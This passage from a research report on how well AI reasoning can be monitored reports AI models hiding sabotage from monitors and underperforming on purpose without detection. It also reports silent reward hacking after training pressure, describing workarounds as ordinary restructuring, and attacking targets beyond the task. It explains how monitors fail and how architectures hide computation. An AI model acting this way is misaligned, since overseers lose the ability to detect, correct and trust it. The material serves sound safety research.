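The score is also unstable when the effect is small, since R is then close to zero. Bürger and colleagues count an attribute for a given record only if it raises the probability of the target answer by more than 8 percentage points. An attribute with no effect could appear to reach that threshold up to 14% of the time with 100 responses per condition, but only about 0.02% of the time with 1,000.

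They selected attributes and calculated the scores on separate batches of 1,000 responses. With a single batch, attributes whose effect looked large by luck would be more likely to pass the threshold, and the same luck would make R too high and the score too low.

### Diagnoses with a missing reason

For these measurements, a task has to be hard without a chain of thought, and the model must be unlikely to guess the answer. Bürger and colleagues chose three:

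- diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 details in real patient records from the 1980s;
- diagnosing one of 48 diseases from a synthetic patient's age, sex and answers to interview questions;
- naming which of 14 sports an Olympic athlete competed in from eight facts, such as height, country and host city.

The experiments also included ordinary multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, as a check on the method. Earlier studies had found that models often follow hints on such questions without saying so.

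The main results come from Qwen3-8B. The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger with 31 billion parameters. To find out whether a model needed its chain of thought, they made it answer immediately and measured the probability it gave to the target answer. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if that probability was below 1%.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the chains of thought and judged whether each attribute was absent, merely restated or used as a reason. Only attributes used as a reason counted towards the mention rate, because many responses begin by summarising the patient's record, which can include the patient's sex even if the rest of the text never uses it. The researchers checked 498 labels by hand and agreed with the judge on 93% to 95% of them.

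On the thyroid task, two attributes scored close to zero even when the model needed its chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a line saying whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. These averages cover only the records in which the attribute passed the 8-point threshold, not all the model's diagnoses. On the synthetic patients, sex and age also scored well below 1. Two other attributes, a family history of anaemia and the host city of an athlete's Games, fell short of 1 by amounts that could be due to chance.

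The influence pushed the model towards the correct diagnosis in all of these cases, so nobody reading the results would have had reason to suspect it. The researchers measured the effect of removing statements, not changing them, so the 19% figure shows that stating the patient's sex made a difference, but not whether the model treated men and women differently.

As expected, Qwen3-8B often failed to mention the hint in its reasoning, but it could also give the hinted answer without reasoning. Unexpectedly, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B followed the hint on some questions only when they wrote a chain of thought, yet they still often didn't mention it. After-the-fact justification may therefore not explain every earlier case in which a model's reasoning left out a hint.

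### An influence that went through the text

These results don't show how the patient's sex affected the answer. The model might have worked through the laboratory values in writing, then used the patient's sex directly from the prompt in the last forward pass. In that case, no one could have found the influence by reading the written reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on the thyroid task:

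1. They took chains of thought that the model had written without the attribute in the prompt.
2. They cut each one off at 20 evenly spaced points and made the model answer immediately. This showed where it had settled on an answer.
3. At that point they put the attribute into the prompt, but kept the written text and its entries in the key-value cache as they were. The model then had a single forward pass in which to use the attribute.
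4. They compared the resulting change in the answer with the attribute's total effect.

If the model could add the influence at the end, the two effects should be about equal. But the late addition produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. The researchers conclude that most of the influence depended on the written reasoning, which makes these failures at least level 2.

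They then repeated the test with only the words held fixed. The model could recompute its internal vectors for the text with the attribute in context, so information about the attribute could also travel through the cache. The figures rose to 8% for sex and 22% for the thyroxine query. Most of the effect was still missing, which suggests that the attributes influenced the diagnosis mainly by changing what the model wrote.

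So the text seems to have been largely a choke point for this information, yet a monitor reading the text still missed it. The evidence covers only one diagnosis, a mild form of underactive thyroid, with 13 records for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. The effects along different paths also may not sum to the total effect. But the experiment separates coverage from readability more clearly than a count of unmentioned hints can.

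Bürger and colleagues suggest three possible mechanisms. The attribute might bias many small steps of the reasoning. The model might use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges for men and women without saying so. Or it might reason about the attribute internally and leave this out of the text.

The first mechanism would be especially hard to detect in a single transcript. Suppose a model is slightly more likely to call a hormone level "raised" rather than "borderline" when the patient is a woman. Either word may be reasonable, and the argument that follows from it may be sound. Comparing a thousand transcripts for each version of the record could reveal the difference in proportions, but a monitor usually has only one transcript.

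### What the score assumes

To calculate R, Bürger and colleagues assume that the model does not reach the target answer more often for unrelated reasons when the attribute is present. They also assume that an attribute with a substantial, systematic effect is a key factor behind the answer, so they expect the reasoning to mention it. They acknowledge that such an attribute could instead repeatedly tip close decisions without being a key factor in any of them.

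*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a related objection to tests with hints, arguing that leaving out a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful because a step-by-step account in words cannot cover everything a model computes. That is a fair defence of the reasoning as an explanation, but it does not help when a monitor has to detect the particular influence the text left out.

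The score also has no penalty for over-reporting. A model that described every attribute as important would get a perfect score, but its transcripts would be useless to a monitor. Guan and colleagues guard against this by counting false alarms, but Bürger and colleagues argue that their experiments provide no reliable cases to count. When the model gives another answer, the attribute may have pushed it towards that answer. When the attribute is missing from the prompt, a monitor could pass the test just by noticing that the opening summary doesn't list it.

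The test for necessity also has a weakness. A model that fails when it must answer immediately might succeed after a run of filler tokens, which would mean it needs extra computation but not the words. Some cases counted as level 1 could therefore belong at level 0. The fixed-text experiment is less exposed to this problem because it directly measures how much the influence depends on what the model writes.

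The tasks are all harmless, and the models are all much smaller than leading systems. Even so, the experiments took about 5,000 hours on data-centre processors, mostly because each attribute of each record required thousands of chains of thought.

### Where reading the text works

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, got a more encouraging result in August 2025. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and tested whether an automated monitor could tell when a model had used a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that the clue had been used. Monitoring was also more reliable for more complex reasoning.

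Both results can be right. In METR's study, the models needed written reasoning to use the clue itself, so they had to devote part of the text to it. But a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without being the subject of any reasoning step. Bürger and colleagues propose that reasoning becomes monitorable at level 3.m if m is large enough, that is, when the monitored property takes many consecutive steps. They did not test this, and nobody has measured how large m would have to be. They know of two earlier experiments in which the chain of thought was demonstrably necessary and monitoring worked perfectly or almost perfectly, and they think one of them very likely reached level 3.m.

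They also say the hypothesis may fail if training has put direct pressure on the text, if the reasoning has become illegible, or if the model is good at controlling what it writes. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used.

The length of a chain of thought is also only a rough guide to how easily it can be monitored. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma that generates text by a different method, was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model despite writing less on every test.

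The practical value of the reasoning text depends on what a monitor could learn without it. Researchers can measure this by giving one monitor only the actions and another the reasoning as well. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses three versions of the monitor, which get the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or everything. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call the gain from the reasoning "uplift" and want developers to publish it.

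A monitor can spot an agent deleting a customer database from the command itself, so the agent's reasoning may add little, whereas if the agent gives a wrong answer on purpose, the answer alone may reveal nothing. A developer that reports only how often a monitor with full access succeeds could be crediting the chain of thought for cases the monitor would have caught without it.

### An accidental penalty at Google

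Training can make a chain of thought less informative without any change to the architecture. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gave figures from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

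Cheng (2026) reproduces the key passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning that the reasoning did not mention them, rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

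A monitor that searched this run's reasoning for such words would have indicated that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Most hacks were still visible in the text, so the monitor would have kept catching some and might have appeared to work.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Statements about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

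Nothing in this account suggests that the path from one forward pass to the next changed. The tokens could carry as much information as before, and the calculated opaque serial depth would have been the same at the beginning and end of the run. Only the model's habits changed. It evidently did not need to discuss these shortcuts in order to take them, so it could learn to leave them out of the text and keep taking them.

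### What a safety argument may claim

A safety case is a document in which developers explain why they believe a system will not cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines one with two parts. The developer first shows that the model cannot carry out a dangerous act without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought to do so. The paper's example is a model that copies itself out of the developer's computers.

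This argument doesn't require the chain of thought to be a faithful account of everything the model does. The chain of thought can include irrelevant remarks and leave out harmless computation, so an unmentioned influence on a thyroid diagnosis doesn't refute the argument. But the results of Bürger and colleagues show that a developer can't assume the dangerous part of a job will be visible just because the model needs written reasoning for the whole job. The coding model, for example, may be able to cheat on an assignment without writing any reasoning, even if it needs pages of reasoning to complete the assignment.

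The developer therefore has to identify the part of the job that makes it dangerous and show that this part requires sustained reasoning of its own. Planning a model's escape from a secure network probably does, but slightly favouring one supplier in a long report probably doesn't, because the preference could influence many small judgements without the model ever explicitly reasoning about it. In a January 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly described chain-of-thought monitoring as most effective against harms that require complex reasoning and expected it to miss harms that don't.

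Tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do without its chain of thought. Schulz warns that a model may reason in its reply to the user, which makes it look more capable without written reasoning than it is. Underestimating the model is more dangerous, and can happen if, for example, the test doesn't allow filler tokens.

For the second part, Schulz suggests testing whether the model can evade the monitor when given more and more help: an explanation of how the monitoring works, strategies for hiding, private space to plan, and automated attempts to improve those strategies. A widely used model may encounter any of these in its prompts, including published papers on how to encode reasoning, so he thinks the monitor has to withstand them all. With enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, models learn to evade it completely. The developer must therefore argue that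 ordinary training has not applied comparable pressure, and there is no rigorous way to compare the two. The accident at Google shows that a developer may also apply such pressure unintentionally.

Good test results also cannot rule out rare failures. If a monitor catches the dangerous plan in all 300 independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such plans. That may be enough if the model rarely tries, but not if thousands of copies try repeatedly and a single success would be catastrophic. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble the attempts the model would make in practice.

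Monitorability has to be tested again for each new model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI has reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Davies and Bearman looked for five indicators they consider important in what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. No company reported all five, although each was reported by at least one company.

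When an influence needs no sustained reasoning, a developer can do better by testing behaviour directly. To find out whether an illness affects a hiring model's decisions, the developer can remove any mention of it from the applicants' files, run the model many times on the original and edited files, and compare how often it recommends each applicant. Bürger and colleagues needed the same kind of comparison to tell that the reasoning had left anything out.

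## Models that carry hidden state past the tokens

The accident at Google changed what a model wrote, but not how one forward pass connects to the next. Several recent designs do change that connection. They feed results from the upper layers back to the first layer without turning them into written tokens, and some of them still write ordinary text while they do so.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

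The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, keeps the top-layer vector that a standard model discards after choosing a token. It combines the vector with the token it has just sampled and uses the result as the next input. They call this latent feedback. If h is the top-layer vector and e is the vector for the sampled token, the next input is

(W·h) ⊙ σ(G·e).

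W and G are learned matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For example, if W·h is (2, −1, 4) and σ(G·e) is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the next input is (1.8, −0.5, 0.4). The numbers come from the hidden vector h, and the token only scales them. The researchers chose this form because they worried that a model given a simple sum might learn to ignore h. A smaller experiment found no sign of that.

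The test model has 1 billion parameters, and the vector it feeds back can hold up to nearly 1,500 times as many bits as a token.

Feedback also lets a layer use what higher layers computed at earlier positions. In a 60-layer model, the top-layer vector from the previous token enters at the bottom, so layer 5 can draw on earlier results from all 60 layers rather than only the first four. But all the results fed back this way have to fit into one vector, so layer 5 cannot look up each one separately.

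Wang and colleagues checked this with linear probes. They gave the model short texts that set a variable to 0 or 1, continued with irrelevant operations and ended in a colon. In standard mode, a probe on the first layer's input at the colon did no better than chance at identifying the variable, because that input is the same for every colon. With one step of feedback, the probe was right every time. The researchers note that this shows the information is available there, but not that the model uses it.

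### Training and results

A standard transformer can train on every position of a text at once, because no position needs the top-layer result from the one before. Latent feedback creates exactly that dependence. Wang and colleagues get around it by running the model over the whole text several times:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one, and the program saves the top-layer vector at each position.
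2. The program moves these vectors one position to the right, combines each with the token there, and runs the model again on all positions in parallel.
3. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second.

Training penalises prediction errors in every pass. To save computation, the researchers used ordinary single passes for the first 75% of training. When they used only two passes for the rest, the model became unstable once feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes in 3% of all batches fixed this for a model trained on 200 billion tokens, but not for one trained on 400 billion. The 400-billion-token run was stable when they used three passes throughout the last quarter of training.

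The table gives results for that model after it had also learned to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, with one attempt per problem. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts works.

| Problems solved | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback model, feedback on | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
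|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, overall, latent feedback helps about as much as training on 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes raised this model's training compute by half, so the design mainly helps developers who are short of good text. Once the model was trained, feedback slowed text generation by only 2.3%.

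Feedback also often shortened the reasoning, at least before instruction tuning and when the prompt contained no worked examples. This is consistent with the model keeping some intermediate results in the vector instead of writing them down. The effect weakened after instruction tuning, perhaps because the solutions in the tuning data spelled out every step. Raschka notes that the study did not test whether simply making the model larger would also shorten its reasoning, or whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

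### The same depth with fewer tokens in the way

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback does not change the total serial depth of generating a text, apart from constant factors, but *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* lists the full-bandwidth transformer among the designs that would raise opaque serial depth the most. Both are right, because total serial depth includes the whole chain of computation, while opaque serial depth is only the longest stretch without a readable token.

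A forward pass of the 60-layer model has a depth of 5,160, so when the model writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of computation has about 5.2 million steps, with or without feedback. In the standard version, that chain has to go through a written token at least once every 5,160 steps. With feedback, each top-layer vector goes straight into the next forward pass, so the chain can run through all 1,000 passes without going through a written token. The opaque serial depth therefore rises from 5,160 to about 5.2 million for the same number of written tokens. Wang and colleagues themselves say that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

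The complete transcript still determines what the model will do next, since anyone with the weights could recompute every hidden vector from the tokens. But so much unseen computation can follow from the transcript that reading it has become more like reading the prompt.

The figure of 5.2 million is an upper limit, and the small model probably used far less. Some evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt the key-value cache from saved text. An exact reconstruction has to process the text one token at a time, but they tried the parallel passes from training instead. On four mathematics solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cache with an error of about 1.2%, compared with nearly 1% from rounding alone. The model's first choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions.

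Three passes can follow the feedback across only a few tokens, so they should have given a much worse match if the model had been building up a hidden calculation over hundreds of tokens. On these four problems, the model seems to have used feedback mostly over short distances. That is not surprising, since it never trained with more than three passes, and it provides little evidence about what a larger model might learn from reinforcement learning on long tasks.

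A monitor can still cover the path from one token to the next if it reads the fed-back vector along with the token and the cache. Wang and colleagues suggest developing probes for this purpose. An investigator with only a transcript and the weights could use the three-pass method to recover approximate vectors and run the probes on those.

A design from November 2026 would make such monitoring harder. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that feedback from layer 7 worked better than feedback from the top layer in an eight-layer model, as did feedback from layer 8 in a ten-layer one. They therefore let every attention and feed-forward block read what the blocks at its own depth and above produced at the previous token. This needed about 1.1% more computation per token and gave better predictions than the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes they tested. Their largest model, with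 4 billion parameters, averaged 47.0% accuracy on 17 tests, compared with 45.1% for the standard design.

In a 60-layer model of this kind, the outputs of all 120 blocks can pass directly to the next token. A result from layer 30 could go straight to layer 5 of the next token, and a probe on the top-layer vector might not detect it.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka describes two released examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation with the weights of 48.

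Looping reduces the memory needed for weights and can also reduce training compute. Raschka reports on SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with the same compute per token, number of parameters and cache size. SMELT estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. In another study he describes, looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could memorise.

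Running the 60-layer stack twice doubles its opaque serial depth from 5,160 to 10,320. On the trend Sheffield and colleagues project, ordinary models would take three to four years to gain that much depth. But replacing 120 separate layers with 60 layers run twice does not change the depth, so knowing that a model loops is not enough to tell whether its depth has gone up.

In a looped model, the last loop's results can reach the first loop at the next token only through the written token, so the token bottleneck remains. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* makes this point in defence of looped models, arguing that they build up no more hidden state over a transcript than an ordinary transformer does. The residual stream also remains a choke point, because a looped model is equivalent to a deeper transformer in which some layers share weights.

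The number of loops may not be fixed. Raschka describes a research model with 3.5 billion parameters that has two initial layers, four looped layers and two final ones. Whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. Going from 8 to 64 raises the number of layers a vector passes through from 36 to 260 without changing the weights. A safety test at 8 loops would therefore not cover the same model at 64.

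Probes at each loop can score perfectly without showing what the loops computed. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima probed a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. The probes scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes that saw only the input.

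### When loops share a cache

Each loop normally has its own section of the key-value cache. To save memory, a developer can make several loops share a section, and this can remove the token bottleneck.

Suppose a model runs six loops per token but has only three cache sections. Loop 4 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 5 overwrites loop 2, and loop 6 overwrites loop 3. At the next token, loop 1 reads the results that loop 4 stored at earlier positions. It can build on them and pass its own result up to loop 4, which stores it for loop 1 to read at the following token. Each token adds three loops to this chain of computation, none of which has to appear in the text.

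If each loop runs the 60-layer stack, the chain can reach a depth of about 15.5 million after 1,000 tokens. Counting only the loops per token would give a depth of 30,960 (6 × 5,160). Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that sharing a cache between different depths makes opaque serial depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

If loops share a cache but later loops only read what the first loop stored, their results cannot pass back to the first loop. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between the model's two loops. This halved the cache's size but made the model perform worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

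### Thinking without tokens

Coconut, a method from Meta, goes further than latent feedback because the model writes no tokens while it reasons. Instead, it feeds its top-layer vector directly back in as the next input. According to *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a forum post about the method, the model first learns to write a complete chain of thought. In each later training stage, the developers remove one written step from the beginning of the chain and replace it with one or more forward passes that produce only vectors.

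After 1,000 such passes, the 60-layer model would have an opaque serial depth of about 5.2 million, the same as the full-bandwidth transformer. With Coconut, a monitor has only the vectors, while the full-bandwidth transformer also writes 1,000 tokens that a monitor can read. Those tokens may reveal a good deal, even if the model could have left that information out.

A narrow channel can also be unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method that teaches a model to reason in invented symbols. Each symbol carries only a few bits but has no meaning in human language, so they count the depth as they do for Coconut.

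### Recurrent layers

Recurrent layers, such as those in Kimi K3, also carry hidden state from token to token in their running summary s. In a simple version, the update at position t is

s(t) = a(t)·s(t−1) + b(t),

where a(t) and b(t) depend on the layer's current input. After 1,000 tokens, the summary has gone through 1,000 updates, which looks like a long serial computation. But two updates can be combined into one of the same form:

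s(t) = a(t)·a(t−1)·s(t−2) + a(t)·b(t−1) + b(t).

A circuit can combine 1,000 updates in ten rounds by merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, so opaque serial depth rises only moderately. The layers in Kimi K3 use a more complicated update, but Sheffield and colleagues say it has a similar shortcut.

For other recurrent layers, whose updates nobody knows how to combine in this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound that grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, a hidden chain could have up to 1,060 steps, each about as deep as a layer, whereas latent feedback would allow 60,000. The recurrent bound is lower because a recurrent layer passes its summary only to the same layer at the next token. Information can move to later tokens and higher layers, but it can return to the bottom layer only through a written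 token.

The table compares the designs for the 60-layer model after 1,000 tokens or, for Coconut, 1,000 hidden steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | What a monitor must read to cover the path between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,160 | Token and cache |
| Layers run twice, separate caches | 10,320 | Token and the caches of both loops |
| Recurrent layers like Kimi K3's | Moderately above 5,160 | Token, cache and running summaries |
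| Latent feedback | About 5.2 million | Token, cache and fed-back vector |
| Coconut | About 5.2 million | Fed-back vector and cache |
| Six loops sharing three cache sections | About 15.5 million | Token and shared cache |

The last row shows that a monitor may have to read the same places as in a standard transformer, even though far more unseen computation passes through them.

### DiffusionGemma

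The depth of all these designs depends on treating their hidden vectors as unreadable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a June 2026 study from Google DeepMind, tested whether a released model's hidden vectors are unreadable.

DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas. At each step, it predicts a token for every position, keeps the predictions with fairly high probability and replaces the others with random tokens. It repeats this up to 48 times, but usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. It therefore produces 16 to 21 tokens per step on average, while an ordinary model produces one token per forward pass. The model then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts the next one.

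Each step passes the canvas and one extra vector per position to the next step. This vector is an average of the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the vector is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog".

If nobody can read what passes between steps, the longest unreadable stretch covers all 48 steps. The researchers calculated its depth as 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read what passes between steps, the stretch covers only one step and its depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The researchers used Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. With the usual number of steps, the higher figure would be about a third as large.

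To find out which case applied, the researchers limited what the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept each token probability above 3% and made all other tokens equally likely. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it did not need finer information from the vectors for these tasks.

They then examined the remaining tokens, using 800 prompts from real conversations. Even in the first steps, more than 85% were the final token at that position, a final token from up to ten positions away, or a word similar in meaning to one of these. Most of the content evidently consisted of guesses about the text. When the researchers instead kept the eight likeliest tokens at every position, performance was also unaffected, but many of the tokens had no clear relation to the text. These unrelated tokens were probably noise, though the researchers could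 not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

These results support the lower figure for the tasks tested. The unrestricted model might still use the rest of the vector, for example in rare situations the tests did not include. An operator could get a stronger guarantee by leaving the restriction on permanently. Even then, the exact probabilities might carry information that a list of likely words would not show.

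Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a model of high depth because their rule excludes blends of tokens, regardless of what researchers can decode from them today. They also expect such decoding to work less well as models grow. The DeepMind team agrees that its result may not apply to other models. The result depends on how DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from ordinary tokens, and a lot of reinforcement learning could make those vectors harder to read.

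A monitor of DiffusionGemma also needs more than the finished text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 did not appear in the answer.

A monitor would have to save the likely tokens at every step to see this. For a canvas that takes 16 steps, it would save 4,096 sets of predictions instead of 256 tokens. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma in tests, but this may be weak evidence about reasoning within a canvas, because most answers in those tests filled many canvases, and only text passes from one canvas to the next.

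Researchers could run these experiments because they had access to the model's internals. When a company does not publish a model's design, outsiders cannot check whether the model carries hidden state past the tokens. Redwood Research has proposed that companies show independent experts their unredacted monitorability results, including those for internal prototypes near the frontier. The experts would also run further tests and publish their findings.

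## GPT-6 Astra: a released model with less informative reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Outsiders cannot inspect the model's design, but OpenAI has published results on how well its monitors worked with the model's chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models. Most of the comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced in July as OpenAI's flagship.

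### What the tests measure

In each test, Astra does a task, and a monitor (GPT-5.6 Sol) answers a question about what Astra did. Most of the tests are the intervention, process and outcome-property tests from Guan and colleagues. OpenAI repeats the tests with three monitors. One sees the prompt and the chain of thought, another sees the prompt, the tool calls and the final output, and the third sees everything. The score is the share of real cases flagged times the share of harmless cases left unflagged, which is the score from *The First Few Tokens Matter* without the square root.

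OpenAI compares Sol and Astra at the same reasoning setting and at the same chain-of-thought length. The first comparison is closer to what a monitor would face in practice, because an operator who switches from Sol to Astra and keeps the setting gets a much shorter chain of thought. The second shows whether Astra's chain of thought is also less informative for its length.

### Results by condition

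When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. At the medium setting, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence. Astra also wrote nothing, or almost nothing, more often than Sol.

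On three tests, the gap largely closed once the texts were long enough. One of these tests uses coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. On that test, Astra still did worse in short texts, partly because it tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol was more likely to admit to getting around a constraint.

Astra's reasoning was still less informative, even when it was longer, on two other tests, one about destructive actions and one with health questions that include a patient's opinion. In both, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their thyroid diagnoses.

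The monitor did better with Astra than with Sol when it saw only the actions and the final output. On two tests, including the one with patients' opinions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Other gains are weaker evidence of Astra's openness, because some came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and on one test Astra hid a violation less skilfully.

The monitor that saw everything also did worse with Astra at most lengths, so Astra's more revealing actions did not make up for the information missing from its reasoning.

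### More control over the text, and less need for it

OpenAI also tested whether Astra can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating content out of its chain of thought. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In its own version of the test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and found that control still declines considerably over longer reasoning.

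In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes little serial computation, so the model could do it in its forward passes without written reasoning. In another example, it worked through a physics problem while alternating upper and lower case. The control score therefore combines the ability to shape written reasoning the model needs with the ability to write about something else when it needs none.

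Astra needs written reasoning less often than its predecessors. OpenAI reports that it completes a much wider range of tasks with reasoning switched off, even when it must give a number immediately and cannot move its working into the reply or a tool call. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics is 30.9 minutes and Sol's is 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI does not plan to let customers switch reasoning off, but the ability also matters when reasoning is on, because Astra can leave out whatever it doesn't need to write.

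### When the model has a reason to hide something

In other tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave, and in some of them also to avoid detection. In one test, a monitor given only the reasoning caught every successful violation when the prompt did not mention monitoring. Telling Astra that such a monitor existed, without asking it to hide anything, made it write much less reasoning, and the monitor then caught substantially fewer violations. Some successful violations had no reasoning text. A monitor also given the actions still caught every successful violation.

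Astra was also better than Sol at hiding sabotage from a monitor that saw only its reasoning. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor with access to everything. OpenAI's production system is less sensitive because it is used to select which cases justify paging the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided being flagged at that top priority level.

Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to do badly. When OpenAI also told them to hide it, a monitor checking the reasoning for this behaviour caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

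In the test with the most reassuring result, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while doing a programming job. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with access to everything always noticed the extra mathematics, and OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. This inference goes somewhat beyond what the test supports, because the secret problem required long reasoning of its own and the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics. A harmful step inside a long, legitimate task may not need any separate written reasoning.

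### OpenAI's case for the release

OpenAI defends the release mainly by arguing that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In one test, the models faced extremely hard security problems with an unauthorised shortcut available. At the maximum reasoning setting, Sol seriously attempted the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

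The second result is weaker than the first because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replayed tasks from the chain of thought. If the monitor's detection rate for serious misbehaviour was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, that alone could explain the difference. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the improvement remained when OpenAI excluded those cases.

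AISI's simulations of difficult security tasks gave less favourable results. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every use of Astra with tools in the external deployment, which takes significant computing power. The monitor checks both reasoning and actions, the combination that worked best against sabotage, but does not cover answers given without tools. OpenAI adds that it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it does not specify the limit.

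### The dispute over the architecture

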